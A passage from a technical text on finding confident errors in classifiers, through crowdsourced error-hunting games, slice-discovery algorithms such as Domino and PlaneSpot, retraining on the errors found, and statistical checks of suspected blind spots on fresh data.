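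Picking uncertain cases worked well here because cases near the boundary show where the slice ends, though the same strategy works badly for finding confident errors. For the slice of comments tagged "disagree", 250 labels out of a possible 12,504 were enough to classify membership with 85.8% accuracy. Slices that share obvious words, such as comments about women or Christians, were easier to recognise than those based on readers' reactions. Zhang and colleagues used slices that people had already defined, so the experiment measured how many labels it takes to mark out a known slice and did not test whether the method can discover an unknown one.

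## Asking people to find confident errors

The search algorithms in the last section can find only errors in the pool of inputs they search. If the pool contains no white dogs, they cannot reveal that a model mistakes white dogs for cats, no matter how many labels they use. But a person trying to fool the model can think of a white dog and find a picture of one.

### Beat the Machine

Attenberg and colleagues turned this idea into a game called Beat the Machine, which they described in 2011 and again in an extended paper in 2015. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to find web pages that a classifier gets wrong. They ran the game on two classifiers, the hate-speech filter from the first section and a detector of adult content. Workers earned 1 cent for every five pages they submitted and up to 50 cents for each page that the classifier had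 misclassified. Separate judges decided what each page contained.

In the first version, workers waited between a few minutes and a few hours for a judge to review their pages, so they couldn't tell whether they were playing well. The second version showed the classifier's decision immediately, but most workers then looked for the errors that were easiest to find. Hate speech is so rare that a classifier makes far more false alarms than misses (999 to 1 in the earlier example of 20,000 pages), so Attenberg and colleagues mostly received harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, when they wanted hateful pages that it had missed. Some workers also submitted random pages and claimed every time that the classifier was wrong.

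The next version split the game into two tasks, one for offensive pages that the classifier passes and one for harmless pages that it flags. The system could then immediately reject submissions that had no chance of qualifying, which also made cheating harder. In a search for missed hate speech, for example, it could reject any page that the classifier clearly flagged as hateful.

Attenberg and colleagues then changed the pay, because a flat bonus rewards low-confidence errors as much as high-confidence ones, and low-confidence errors are easier to find. In the final version, the bonus rose with the classifier's confidence in its mistake, reaching 50 cents at close to 100% confidence. Workers also got a small bonus for pages that the classifier got right with low confidence.

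Attenberg and colleagues compared the workers' submissions with the sample by confidence bins described earlier, which student interns had labelled. The hate-speech filter misclassified 27% of the pages that workers submitted and 9% of the sampled pages. For adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. The errors that workers found were also more severe. A quarter of them were offensive pages that the classifier had passed as harmless with 100% confidence, while most of the sampled errors were close calls. If that fraction holds for hate speech alone, workers submitted about 15 pages for each of these 100%-confidence errors.

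Nearly three-quarters of the submissions were not errors, which is odd because workers saw the verdict in advance. Workers may have submitted some of them to earn the small bonus for uncertain pages, and may have disagreed with the judges about others.

### The missing search time

The comparison counts submissions but not the time workers spent searching. They could look at dozens of pages and submit only the promising ones, and Attenberg and colleagues don't report how long the search took.

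For errors of any kind, the missing figure could reverse the result. Sampling by bin takes about 11 labels to find one hate-speech error, and the game takes about 4 submissions, so the game saves working time only if finding and judging a submission takes less than three times as long as labelling a sampled page. The margin is much wider for missed hateful pages, because by the earlier estimate a reviewer needs 316 hours to find one by checking the pages that the filter passed. If the game's errors were all missed pages, the game would still be faster even if each submission took nearly 80 hours to find.

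The submissions also can't show how common the errors are, even with reweighting, because nobody knows how likely a worker was to come across a particular page.

### Do the errors have anything in common?

To check whether the workers had found systematic failures or just oddities, Attenberg and colleagues trained a new model, on the errors alone, to distinguish pages the original classifier had wrongly passed from pages it had wrongly flagged. They then tested the new model on errors held back from its training. If every error were a one-off, the model would have no pattern to learn and do little better than guessing. It did well, and better than a model trained the same way on the sampled pages. Each model did badly on the other's pages, which suggests that the game and the sampling had found different kinds of failure.

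This is good evidence that the errors were not isolated, but part of the pattern may come from how the workers searched. Someone who finds a page that the filter gets wrong will probably look for more like it, and people were looking for different things in the two tasks. The test also can't show how much of the filter's blind spot the submissions covered.

### Contradicting a rule

Beat the Machine gives workers no hint about where to look. In *Contradict the Machine*, Vandenhof and Law (2019) gave workers hints by summarising the classifier's confident predictions as short rules, such as "if a review contains *best* and not *bad*, the model will call it positive". Their program learns the rules by fitting a decision tree to the model's predictions.

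A worker sees a rule and an input that matches it, and that the model has confidently assigned to the critical class. The worker then does one of three things:

1. If the model's prediction is already wrong, report the error.
2. If it is right, edit the text so that the true class changes but the rule still applies.
3. If that seems impossible, reject the task.

For example, a worker might change "the best film of the year" to "the best part was leaving early". The review is now negative but still contains "best" and not "bad", so the model will probably classify it as positive.

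Vandenhof and Law ran the task on Mechanical Turk with 10,000 film reviews, 500,000 food reviews and 5,000 text messages, some of which were spam. They created a weakness in each classifier by removing a cluster of similar examples from its training data. They awarded 1 point for each confident error and subtracted a fixed amount for each action by a worker. The task scored 67.5% higher than the bandit search of Lakkaraju and colleagues on film reviews, 32.1% higher on food reviews and 68.5% higher on text messages. Workers contributed substantially both by reporting errors already in the pool and by writing new ones.

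Vandenhof and Law also used a bandit to decide which rule to show next, but picking rules at random worked about as well. The rules themselves helped a great deal, except on the film reviews, where their precision was only 60.7%. The model did not confidently predict "positive" for about four in ten of the reviews that matched a rule, so a worker could satisfy a rule without finding a confident error.

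The classifiers were unusually easy to fool in this way because they used logistic regression on the words in each text and ignored word order. The word "best" counted in favour of a review whatever the sentence meant. Newer language models take context into account, so a rule about single words would probably describe them poorly.

### Describing a pattern

Editing a text produces one error at a time. In *Towards Hybrid Human-AI Workflows for Unknown Unknown Detection*, Liu, Guerra and colleagues (2020) extended Beat the Machine by asking people to look for patterns among confident errors. They used these patterns to train a second classifier that searches for more errors of the same kind.

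The second classifier doesn't have to be precise to save labels. Suppose it picks out all 200 of the invented classifier's night photographs but also 200 daytime ones. The search then takes about 5 labels per error, a tenth of what random checks take. The saving depends on people noticing the right pattern, which is easier for darkness than for an unusual camera angle.

### Comparing captions with what the model learned

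Han, Dong and Demartini (2021), in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, doubted that these methods would work for pictures. Workers can't produce a new photograph as easily as they can rewrite a sentence, and patterns in complicated images are hard to put into words. The researchers asked people only to describe existing pictures.

They trained a classifier on about 1,000 photographs of birds, zebras and trains, then tested it on photographs that also included aeroplanes, giraffes and clocks. The model had no way to get these three classes right, and it called one aeroplane a bird with a confidence of 0.999. The search repeats the following steps:

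1. Collect five short captions for each test image, and turn the nouns in them into a list of features.
2. For each prediction with a confidence of at least 0.65, rank the other images by how similar they are according to the captions, and again according to the model's own features.
3. Pick the 100 images for which the two rankings agree least.
4. Add these images to the training set with labels taken from the captions, and retrain.

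The reasoning is that if people group an aeroplane with other aeroplanes but the model groups it with birds, the model is probably wrong about it. Han and colleagues report that this method found a larger number of confident errors than the bandit or the coverage search when each selected the same number of images.

That comparison omits most of the human work. The bandit and the coverage search need labels only for the images they select, while this method needs captions for all of the roughly 1,000 test images to select 100. Han and colleagues avoided this work by using captions from an existing collection. The captions also make the search nearly unnecessary. They usually name the object in the picture, so comparing the main noun with the model's prediction would reveal most of the errors.

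The first round of selection was also weak. Of the 100 images it picked, 55 belonged to the three missing classes, which made up 51% of the test images anyway.

### Google's public challenge

Google Research ran a contest called CATS4ML, open until April 2021, that asked the public to search for unaltered photographs that fool image classifiers. The photographs came from Open Images, a collection of about 9 million. Competitors submitted a photograph with a label such as "bird" or "muffin", and scored if human raters disagreed with the average prediction of several models about whether the label applied.

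Only ten people took part, but they submitted 10,668 different pairs of picture and label. Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Is a picture of a bird a bird?*, had up to 33 raters judge each pair and compared their answers with those of six Google models. They treated an answer as clear if at least 66% of the raters gave it:

| | Pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No clear answer from the raters | 4,104 | 38.5% |
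| Clear answer, no model wrong | 1,784 | 16.7% |
| Clear answer, one to five models wrong | 4,070 | 38.2% |
| Clear answer, all six models wrong | 710 | 6.7% |

The competitors therefore found thousands of genuine mistakes, including 710 that all six models shared. For 55% of the shared mistakes, many raters blamed a visual resemblance, such as between a bat and a bird. Unusual depictions and misleading backgrounds each accounted for about a third.

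Apart from these mistakes, the largest group is pairs that people could not settle either. Raters disagreed about whether "bird" applies to a painting of a bird, a team mascot or a roast chicken. The wording of the question may matter too. A second group of raters judged 8,326 of the pairs, but they were asked whether a model's answer was right instead of whether the label fitted the picture. About 36% of those pairs changed category, mostly into or out of the unclear group. Beat the Machine's pay scheme depends on each case having an undisputed answer, but people searching for hard cases will often submit ones that don't have one.

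Google Research advertised the contest as a search for confident errors, but the results show only whether a model was wrong. Some mistakes may have had low confidence scores, and ordinary review would have caught those. Without an error rate for randomly chosen pairs, it is also unclear how much the competitors' searching helped.

### Does retraining on the errors help?

The obvious use for a confident error is to correct its label and add it to the training data. Attenberg and colleagues warned that adding a few such extreme cases can distort a simple model. However, boosting, a successful training method, gives more weight to past mistakes.

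Han and colleagues retrained their image classifier after every round. These are the results of the version that added only pictures from the three missing classes:

| Round | Overall accuracy | Error rate, original classes | Error rate, missing classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 5.7% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 7.2% | 26% |
| 9 | 85% | 11.2% | 18% |

Retraining improved the model on the missing classes, and about 100 pictures of each class produced most of the gain. It also made the remaining mistakes easier to catch. At first, the model's wrong predictions had an average confidence of 0.785 on the missing classes, versus 0.678 on the original classes. This difference had disappeared by the second round, which means that many confident errors had become known unknowns.

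But the error rate on birds, zebras and trains doubled. Some of the increase was unavoidable, since a model that has learned about giraffes can mistake a zebra for one. The last four rounds added only two points of accuracy while the original classes got steadily worse, so stopping at round 5 would have been sensible. This version also assumes somebody knows which classes are missing. When the search covered all six classes, it took ten rounds to reach 82%.

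Adding a whole missing class is an easy repair. In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024) tried to repair text classifiers with less obvious weaknesses. The classifiers decided whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC), whether a film review is positive (IMDB), or whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI). To produce additional confident errors, they ran programs that swap words or change letters without altering the meaning. For example, replacing "haphazard" with "thoughtless" in a negative film review caused one.

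Workers saw the original and altered texts, guessed why the model had failed, and suggested another possible cause. They then wrote new labelled examples to match both ideas. GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, did the same job separately. The new examples enlarged each training set by 2%. As a baseline, Lippmann and colleagues instead added the same number of known errors with corrected labels. The table shows the average fall in confident errors, at a threshold of 0.65, across two classifiers (BERT and Llama 2) and two kinds of alteration:

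| Task | Corrected errors only | Examples by people | Examples by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning (MRPC) | 6% | 44% | 28% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 8% | 19% | 24% |
| Question and answer (QNLI) | 10% | 3% | 19% |

Writing new examples usually worked better than adding corrected errors, presumably because new examples cover cases beyond those already found. The exception was the question task, where several workers had misunderstood what to do. In one setting of that task, their examples increased confident errors by 5%.

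All these errors come from deliberately altered text. On the original text, 22 of the 24 classifiers became less accurate after retraining on new examples, by about half a percentage point on average. Lippmann and colleagues describe accuracy as maintained, since no classifier lost more than a point. But half a point means 50 extra mistakes in every 10,000 ordinary inputs, so retraining isn't worthwhile unless unusual inputs are common or mistakes on them are very serious. Retraining also lowered the scores of wrong predictions in general, but the counts don't include how many correct predictions fell below the threshold too.

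### Language models in place of workers

Lippmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 was more effective than people overall, reducing confident errors by 22% compared with 16%. These averages weight each setting roughly by its number of errors, and nearly half of all the errors came from the question task, where the workers did worst. If all 12 settings count equally, the reductions are 23% for GPT-3.5 and 22% for people.

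People did better than GPT-3.5 in all four settings of the same-meaning task. One worker noticed that changing "June 15" to "John 15" turns a date into a Bible reference, which GPT-3.5 missed. GPT-3.5 was more consistent, and its examples cost $46, compared with $1,072 for those from the 168 human participants. Far more capable models have since replaced GPT-3.5, so a repeat of the experiment would probably favour the model more.

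In this experiment, neither the people nor GPT-3.5 had to find the original errors. Song and colleagues used GPT-4o for that in the search described in the last section. Their figures come to about 0.4 cents per error, compared with a bonus of up to 50 cents in Beat the Machine. The tasks are very different, though, because the GPT-4o search ignored confidence and didn't need judges.

Errors are less useful if they are all alike. Lippmann and colleagues gave their human participants two sample answers but gave GPT-3.5 none, because language models tend to produce answers that are too similar when shown samples. They did not measure how varied the resulting examples were.

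*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) describes a way to compare the yield and diversity of search methods. It was designed for automated searches but is equally usable for searches by people. To measure yield, it counts the failures each method finds with the same search budget, excluding duplicates and invalid inputs such as empty messages. To measure diversity, it pools the failures from all the methods, groups them by similar meaning, and then compares random samples of equal size from each method.

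Equal samples matter because a method that finds more failures has more chances to find different kinds. Suppose a language model finds 200 failures of 15 kinds, and workers find 50 failures of 10 kinds. If a random 50 of the 200 cover only 8 kinds, the failures the workers found are more varied. An organisation might still choose the language model, which found more kinds in total and probably cost far less.

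## Profiling the groups to describe a blind spot

A developer needs a description of what is wrong with the model, such as "the model is often confidently wrong about photographs taken in the dark". A list of confident errors, whether an algorithm or a person found them, can't establish this without a comparison to the confident correct predictions. If 40% of the errors are dark photographs, that suggests a blind spot when only 5% of the confident correct predictions are dark, but not when 40% of those are dark too.

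### Comparing errors with correct predictions

The night photographs in earlier sections were an extreme case, with 40% of them wrong. For a milder one, suppose instead that dark photographs make up 5% of the invented classifier's 7,840 confident correct predictions and 40% of its 160 confident errors:

| Confident predictions | Right | Wrong | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark photographs | 392 | 64 | 456 | 14.0% |
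| Other photographs | 7,448 | 96 | 7,544 | 1.3% |
| All | 7,840 | 160 | 8,000 | 2.0% |

Dark photographs are eight times as common among the errors as among the correct predictions, yet the model still gets 86% of them right, because confident errors are rare to begin with. The odds of an error in the slice are the ratio of the two shares times the overall odds:

$$\frac{0.40}{0.05} \times \frac{160}{7{,}840} = 8 \times 0.0204 = 0.163$$

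This is the same as 64 errors to 392 correct predictions.

Some of these errors may be expected given the model's confidence scores. If the average confidence on dark photographs is 0.95, the expected number of errors is 456 × 0.05 = 23, and the model made 64. The expected number for all 8,000 confident predictions is 80, so 57 errors are expected on the other photographs, where the model made 96. Dark photographs therefore account for about half of the 80 errors above the expected total, although they make up only 6% of the confident predictions.

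A 95% interval shows how far chance could have moved the error rate:

$$0.140 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.140 \times 0.860}{456}} = 0.140 \pm 0.032$$

The true error rate for such photographs is probably between 10.8% and 17.2%. Even the lower end is more than twice the 5% that the scores imply, and it is above the 10% at which a £5 check is worth making if an uncaught error costs £50. Checking all 456 dark photographs would cost £2,280 and prevent errors that would cost £3,200.

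These figures are reliable because somebody has labelled all 8,000 predictions, though labelling a random sample would also work. Errors found by a search algorithm or through a game like Beat the Machine can only suggest which property to test.

The comparison should also stay within one class, either the true class or the predicted one. Comparing within the true class gives the clearer diagnosis. For the model that misclassifies white dogs as cats, the errors among real dogs are white and the correct predictions are black, so colour stands out. Among the animals it classifies as cats, the errors are dogs and the correct predictions are cats, so the profile of the errors will include snouts and leads as well as pale fur. But a reviewer who sees a new picture knows only the predicted class, so a rule about which predictions to check has to use that.

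### What the uncertain group adds

The 2,000 uncertain predictions show whether the scores respond to darkness at all. Here are two possibilities:

| Dark photographs in the uncertain group | Dark photographs overall | Share of them that are confident |
|---|---|---|
| 120 (6% of the group) | 576 | 79% |
| 800 (40% of the group) | 1,256 | 36% |

In the first case, coverage for dark photographs is almost the same as the 80% for all photographs. Darkness makes the model less accurate but hardly affects how often it is confident, so a reviewer who relies on the scores gets little warning. In the second case, most dark photographs already go to the reviewer, but the 64 confident errors don't. A stricter threshold for dark photographs might catch many of them.

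### How chance produces false slices

A developer who doesn't yet suspect that darkness causes errors will test many properties, and some will seem linked to errors by chance. Suppose 400 properties have nothing to do with the model's errors, and each applies to a slice of ten confident predictions. If the error rate is 2%, the chance of two or more errors in a slice is 1.6%. About six of the 400 slices will therefore have an error rate of 20% or more, which is higher than the rate for dark photographs.

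That 1.6% is a p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if the property makes no difference. Accepting every property with a p-value below 0.05 lets through up to 5% of the irrelevant ones, or 20 out of 400. The Bonferroni correction divides the limit by the number of tests, which here gives 0.000125. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

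$$p_{(k)} \le 0.05 \times \frac{k}{m},$$

and accepts the first $k$ properties. This aims to keep false slices to about 5% of those accepted. The dark photographs would pass either test easily, since an error rate of 2% implies only 9 errors among 456 predictions.

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), which introduced the tool Slice Finder, compared these corrections on census data. It favours a third one, alpha-investing, which benefits from testing the slices most likely to be problematic first.

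A slice's size matters as much as its error rate. *FreaAI* (2021), which describes another tool for tabular data, gives an example from Adult, a dataset of personal records. The model was 68.8% accurate on a slice of 122 people based on capital gains, and 79.7% accurate on a slice of 8,538 based on age. The age slice had a much lower p-value and contained about 1,730 errors, compared with 38 in the capital gains slice. *FreaAI* warns that small slices are more likely to be artefacts of overfitting, but leaves corrections for multiple tests to future work.

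### Tables of known attributes

The simplest way to profile the groups is to divide the predictions by known or computable attributes. Zhang (2026), in *Can Scene Text Recognition Read Rare Compositions?*, did this for nine specialised models that read words in photographs, such as those on shop signs. The models' overall accuracy on the standard tests was between 89% and 97%. Zhang sorted 6,541 test images into a five-by-five grid by how rare the word was in a reference vocabulary and how rare its rarest three-letter sequence was.

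One of the models, PARSeq, correctly read 99.1% of the words in the middle of the grid but only 85.2% of the 474 in the corner where both the word and its letter sequences were rare. Separate tables for the two attributes would have understated the problem. Among common words, accuracy was only 0.1 percentage points lower for the rarest letter sequences than for the most common ones, but among rare words it was 7.6 points lower. In many of its mistakes, the model read an unfamiliar string as a familiar word, such as the misspelling "VEICHLES" as "VEHICLES".

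Wrong readings in the rare corner had an average confidence of 0.93, compared with 0.89 in the middle. Zhang concludes that the model is most confident where it is most often wrong. The evidence for this is weaker than for the drop in accuracy. At 99.1% accuracy, a cell with a few hundred images contains only about three errors, so the 0.89 is probably an average of only a handful of readings.

The confidence figure is also an average over letters, so a reading with one very doubtful letter can look confident. For example, seven letters at 0.99 and one at 0.50 average 0.93. The lowest letter score may be a better warning. When Zhang trained a small model to choose between two readers' answers, it gave the largest weight to the lowest letter score.

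### Trees fitted to the groups

A table becomes unwieldy with more than two or three attributes. A decision tree can choose the attributes itself. The developer takes the confident predictions, marks each as right or wrong, and trains a small tree to tell the two groups apart. For the invented classifier, the first question might be whether the photograph is dark, and the second whether the camera used a flash:

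| Dark photographs | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With flash | 208 | 8 | 3.7% |
| Without flash | 184 | 56 | 23.3% |

Each path through the tree is a readable rule, such as "dark and without flash". Slice Finder can build such trees or search through combinations of attributes. Lakkaraju and colleagues partition their data using similar patterns, but form them before obtaining any labels. A tree uses the questions that best separate the groups in the data at hand, so the error rates in its branches tend to be more extreme than they will be on new data.

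The same approach can describe what a model gets right. Schetinin, Fieldsend and colleagues (2010), in *A Bayesian Methodology for Estimating Uncertainty of Decisions in Safety-Critical Systems*, wanted one tree that would explain the confident decisions of a whole ensemble. The task was to predict when two aircraft would come dangerously close, using 12 features such as distance and speed. The data were 2,500 radar readings, half for training and half for testing, and 984 of them were alerts. They chose the tree as follows:

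1. Find the trees that correctly classify the largest number of the training examples on which the ensemble is confident and correct. A vote share of 0.99 counted as confident.
2. Remove the training examples that the ensemble gets wrong.
3. Among the trees from step 1, keep those with the fewest mistakes on the remaining examples.
4. Among these, keep the smallest.

In the first of five runs, the ensemble misclassified 14.3% of the test examples, and 62.8% of its predictions were confident and correct. The chosen tree was less accurate than the ensemble, but in four of the five runs it was more accurate than the trees that two standard selection rules picked.

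The result has limits as an explanation. The published tree contains more than 40 questions, so a reader can follow only one path at a time. Step 2 also discards the ensemble's mistakes, so the tree describes only where the ensemble succeeds. A developer would need to fit a tree to the confident errors to describe the blind spots.

### Clusters in the model's internal representation

Tables and trees can find only slices defined by recorded attributes. If nobody has recorded how dark each photograph is, neither method can find the dark ones. Slice discovery algorithms instead use a trained model and a set of labelled examples to look for groups of similar inputs with many errors, which are named afterwards. They measure similarity with an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes for each input so that similar inputs get similar lists.

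d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, use the numbers in the last hidden layer of the model under test. Their method places a "spotlight" with centre $\mu$ in this space and gives each example a weight that falls with its distance from the centre:

$$k_i = \max\big(1 - \tau \lVert x_i - \mu \rVert^2,\; 0\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of example $i$, and a larger $\tau$ makes the spotlight narrower. The method adjusts $\mu$ and $\tau$ to maximise the weighted average loss while keeping the total weight at or above a chosen minimum. Without that minimum, the spotlight could shrink to the single worst example. To find another group, the method reduces the losses of the examples it has already covered and repeats the search.

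This favours confident errors when the loss is the usual one, the negative logarithm of the true class's probability. An error with a true-class probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, five times the loss at a probability of 0.40.

For a model that predicts gender from faces, the spotlights highlighted profile views, young children, shadowed faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. For a model that classifies the sentiment of Amazon reviews, the first spotlight highlighted reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently labelled negative because it was trained on English. The individual reviews with the highest losses were almost all mislabelled, so requiring a group of similar examples helped separate a blind spot from bad labels. Results on chest X-rays and a question-answering test were more ambiguous.

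A group of images still needs a name. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, automated that step with CLIP, a model that places pictures and phrases in the same space, so that a picture of a dog lies close to the words "a dog". Domino has three steps:

1. **Embed.** Compute the CLIP embedding $z_i$ of each image.
2. **Slice.** Fit a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several groups. Each group has a typical embedding, a typical true class and a typical predicted class.
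3. **Describe.** Average the embeddings in a group, subtract the average for its most common class, and return the phrase closest to the result.

The second step maximises

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, \big[P(y_i \mid S_j)\, P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)\big]^{\gamma}$$

where $S_j$ is group $j$, $y_i$ is the true class and $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted one. A larger $\gamma$ makes each group more uniform in its type of error, at the expense of similarity in appearance. The formula doesn't distinguish confident predictions from uncertain ones, so a developer who cares only about confident errors should remove the uncertain group first.

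*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduces PlaneSpot, which groups images partly by confidence. PlaneSpot takes images of one true class, compresses the model's embeddings to two dimensions, adds the model's confidence in the true class as a third, and clusters the resulting points. It then ranks the clusters by their error rate times their number of errors. The slice of dark photographs would score about 9 (0.14 × 64), while a cluster of 12 images that were all errors would score 12. The ranking can therefore place a small cluster made up entirely of errors above a much larger blind spot.

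### How often the algorithms find planted blind spots

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's blind spots, so researchers usually plant some and count how many an algorithm finds. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test settings from photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings. Each setting had a subgroup that was rare in the training data, a subgroup with many wrong labels, or a misleading cue that was correlated with the class. Their algorithm, Domino, found 36% of the planted blind spots, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

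For photographs, Domino's top phrase was the right name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the type of slice. A much simpler method, which just divided the examples by true and predicted class, was more accurate than Domino at finding slices that came from a misleading cue. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like Domino could give developers a false sense of security, since a model may fail on slices that the tool misses.

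Plumb and colleagues measured the share of planted blind spots that each method found, first on artificial pictures of coloured shapes and then on real photographs. One of the methods, Barlow, fits a decision tree to image features:

| Method | Artificial pictures | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |

The drop is larger than it looks, because the test on photographs was more lenient. For artificial pictures, the proposed groups had to cover 80% of a blind spot, and at least 80% of each group had to belong to it. For photographs, both thresholds were 50%.

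All the methods did worse when a model had several blind spots, and they often merged two into one group. Most also had more trouble with narrow blind spots, such as "elephants with people", than with broad ones like "zebras". On the artificial pictures, where every blind spot was known, only 2% to 9% of the proposed groups were false. That rate is unknown for the photographs, because a model trained on them may have blind spots that nobody planted.

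Many later papers report precision at 10, the share of the ten most typical images in a group that belong to the planted slice. This share can be much higher than the share for the whole group. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) tested Domino on Waterbirds, where most land birds appear on land and most water birds on water, and the planted slices are the exceptions. With an ordinary network, Domino's precision at 10 was 53%, but only 5% of all images in the matched groups belonged to the planted slices.

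Results for the same method can also differ widely between papers. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 100% precision at 10 for Domino on Waterbirds. One likely reason for the difference is that Konforti and colleagues replaced the official validation images, in which the exceptions are common, with a sample from the training set, in which they are rare. Their setup is closer to what a developer faces when looking for an unknown blind spot.

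### Newer methods that start from concepts or hypotheses

Konforti and colleagues object that a separate model such as CLIP describes the pictures without any access to how the tested model reached its predictions. For a group of women whom a model had classified as men, Domino's explanation was "man", and another tool's was "native". Their own method, CB-SLICE, works with concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts such as "dark skin" and then use only those to predict the class. It goes as follows:

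1. Find the concepts whose predicted values most affect the class predictions on misclassified examples.
2. Cluster the misclassified examples by the model's scores for these concepts.
3. Describe each cluster by the concepts that most determine which examples belong to it.

The results can distinguish two kinds of failure. In a task that required adding two handwritten digits, one cluster contained sums in which the model misread a 3 on the right as a 2. In another cluster, the model read both digits correctly but gave the wrong sum because it had rarely seen that combination in training. The first failure calls for more varied pictures of the digit 3, and the second for more examples of the combination.

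On four data sets, with concepts and classes trained together, CB-SLICE had a precision at 10 of 83% to 100%, compared with 41% to 86% for Domino. But the list of concepts included the attributes that defined the planted slices, such as the background in Waterbirds. A developer who doesn't know the blind spot may not have the right concept on the list.

GH-ESD instead writes descriptions first and tests them afterwards. Zhang and colleagues at Apple built it for models that locate objects in pictures. A language model proposes hypotheses such as "bicycle lying on the ground", some from general knowledge and some from captions of the images. A second model scores from 0 to 1 how well each object matches a hypothesis. The method keeps a hypothesis if the tested model's error rate rises with the score. It rejected "very distant cars", for example, because the trend was inconsistent.

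To test it, three researchers defined 42 slices from real errors, and annotators spent 1,500 hours marking the objects that belonged to them. On the half that concerned locating objects, GH-ESD's precision at 10 was 73%. HiBug2, which attaches tags to objects and tests combinations of them, reached 63%. The difference in the number of proposals was far larger:

| | Slices proposed | Share that matched a real slice | Share of real slices found |
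|---|---|---|---|
| GH-ESD | 102 | 74% | 90% |
| HiBug2 | 3,666 | 36% | 71% |

A language model judged the matches. Fewer proposals mean fewer chances for false slices. A sentence can also express relations that tags can't, such as "a dumpster that looks like a truck".

The benchmark is easier than real use because Zhang and colleagues replaced the tested models' predictions with correct ones wherever an error did not belong to a defined slice. This removed the isolated errors that make real blind spots hard to see. The usual version of their trend test takes the steepest slope among many small windows of data, and that slope may be steep only by chance. A version using rank correlations performed about as well and remained stable after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

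Used alone, hypotheses from general knowledge reached a precision at 10 of 62%, compared with 21% for those from the images. The gap may partly reflect the benchmark, since experts defined its slices and a language model is likely to suggest the same difficulties as an expert. An unexpected kind of failure could be missing from both the benchmark and the hypotheses.

Specialists may need descriptions in their own terms. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a paper on medical images, notes that automatically discovered groups can be hard to interpret clinically. Its method, CAPRA, therefore ties each group to attributes that people can understand.

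### What people conclude from a slice

These benchmarks measure whether an algorithm recovers a known group, but a developer has to look at the images and draw a conclusion. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested whether people's conclusions are correct in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023). They trained a network to detect objects in everyday photographs, without planting any blind spots. Fifteen computer science students then looked at 12 groups of 20 images and wrote down where they thought the model did badly for each group. Some groups came from Domino, some from PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the model's errors.

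To check a hypothesis such as "broccoli on pizza", the researchers searched for images that matched the description and labelled up to 40 of them. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the object in general. Of the 180 hypotheses, 136 had enough matching images to test:

| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses |
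|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Even with Domino, more than a quarter of the conclusions were wrong by this standard, though some of those may describe real but smaller weaknesses.

Students' hypotheses were no more likely to be correct when their descriptions fitted most of the images. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched a student's description, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses based on the two algorithms. Three students saw each group, and for 75% of the algorithms' groups, at least one student reached a different conclusion from the others.

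Plumb and colleagues had described one way this can happen. Suppose a model detects zebras in 90% of the photographs that also show people. An algorithm that looks for errors may return only the other 10%. The description "zebras with people" fits all of those images, but it suggests that the model fails on every such photograph. The same objection applies to the earlier test of whether the errors from Beat the Machine had anything in common, because errors can share a pattern that is just as common among correct predictions.

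Two tools add the missing correct predictions in different ways. *VISLIX* (2025), a tool for models that locate objects, first clusters the errors together with their surroundings. It then adds correct detections that lie close enough to a cluster and computes the model's precision and recall for the combined group. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) recommends treating discovered slices only as hypotheses. Its tool, SemSlicer, tries to collect every example that fits a written description, whether the model was right or wrong.

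### Checking a blind spot on fresh data

A developer who has picked the worst of many slices should expect its error rate to look better on new data, because luck helped it to stand out. The data that suggested a blind spot therefore can't confirm it. Johnson and colleagues searched for matching images, but apparently in the same collection that the algorithms had already searched. A stricter check uses inputs collected afterwards:

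1. Write down the description, the confidence threshold and the result that would count as confirmation.
2. Have someone who can't see the model's predictions collect new inputs that fit the description.
3. Run the model, keep the confident predictions and obtain their true labels.
4. Compare the number of errors with the number that the scores imply.
5. Do the same for a random sample of new inputs that don't fit the description.

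The last step guards against a model that has become worse at everything, for example because the camera has changed.

For the dark photographs, 150 new confident predictions would be enough to test the description. If the scores average 0.95 and are accurate, we would expect 7 or 8 errors, and there is only about a 4% chance of 13 or more. If the true error rate is 14%, there is about a 98% chance of finding at least 13. At £5 per label, checking them would cost £750. If the description fails and the developer rewrites it, testing the new version requires another fresh sample.

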